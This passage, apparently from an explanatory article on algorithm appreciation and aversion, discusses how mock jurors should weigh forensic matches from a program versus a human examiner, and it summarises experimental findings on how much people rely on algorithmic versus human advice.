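A juror who knows these figures should be 16 points more confident after a match from the program than after one from the examiner. An experiment would record this difference as algorithm appreciation, even though the juror reasoned correctly. A juror who settled on 31% for both sources would be giving the program too little weight, though treating them equally would look fair. A juror who went to 80% after the program's match and 70% after the examiner's would be trusting both too much, especially the examiner.

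The right gap between the program and the examiner also depends on the other evidence in the case. If that evidence already made the odds even, the same match would raise the probability to 98.9% when it came from the program and to 97.8% when it came from the examiner. The difference in accuracy would then have little effect, though it should matter a great deal when the other evidence is weak. Experiments that use cases of different strength could therefore find different gaps even if every juror reasoned perfectly.

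In an experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues found that participants relied more on an algorithm's advice than on a person's, but still less than they should have. Participants guessed a weight and then received advice from either one randomly chosen person or an algorithm based on 314 people's guesses. For the best accuracy, they should have moved their guesses about halfway towards the person's and all the way to the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's and 34% towards the algorithm's, falling short by about 26 percentage points for the person and 66 for the algorithm.

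People are also averse to AI for reasons other than accuracy. *Descriptive Statistics* reports that *d* was still −0.23 when studies described the AI as performing as well as the human. When studies described the AI as better, *d* was −0.11. That difference could be due to chance, but people who cared only about accuracy should have clearly preferred the AI.

Most experiments in the table gave participants no error rates. Even in the warrant experiment, where every source's stated confidence was 75%, participants could doubt that an informant's 75% was as reliable as a program's. In future studies, researchers could ask mock jurors how often they think each source reports a false match, and then check whether the weight they give that source fits their estimate.
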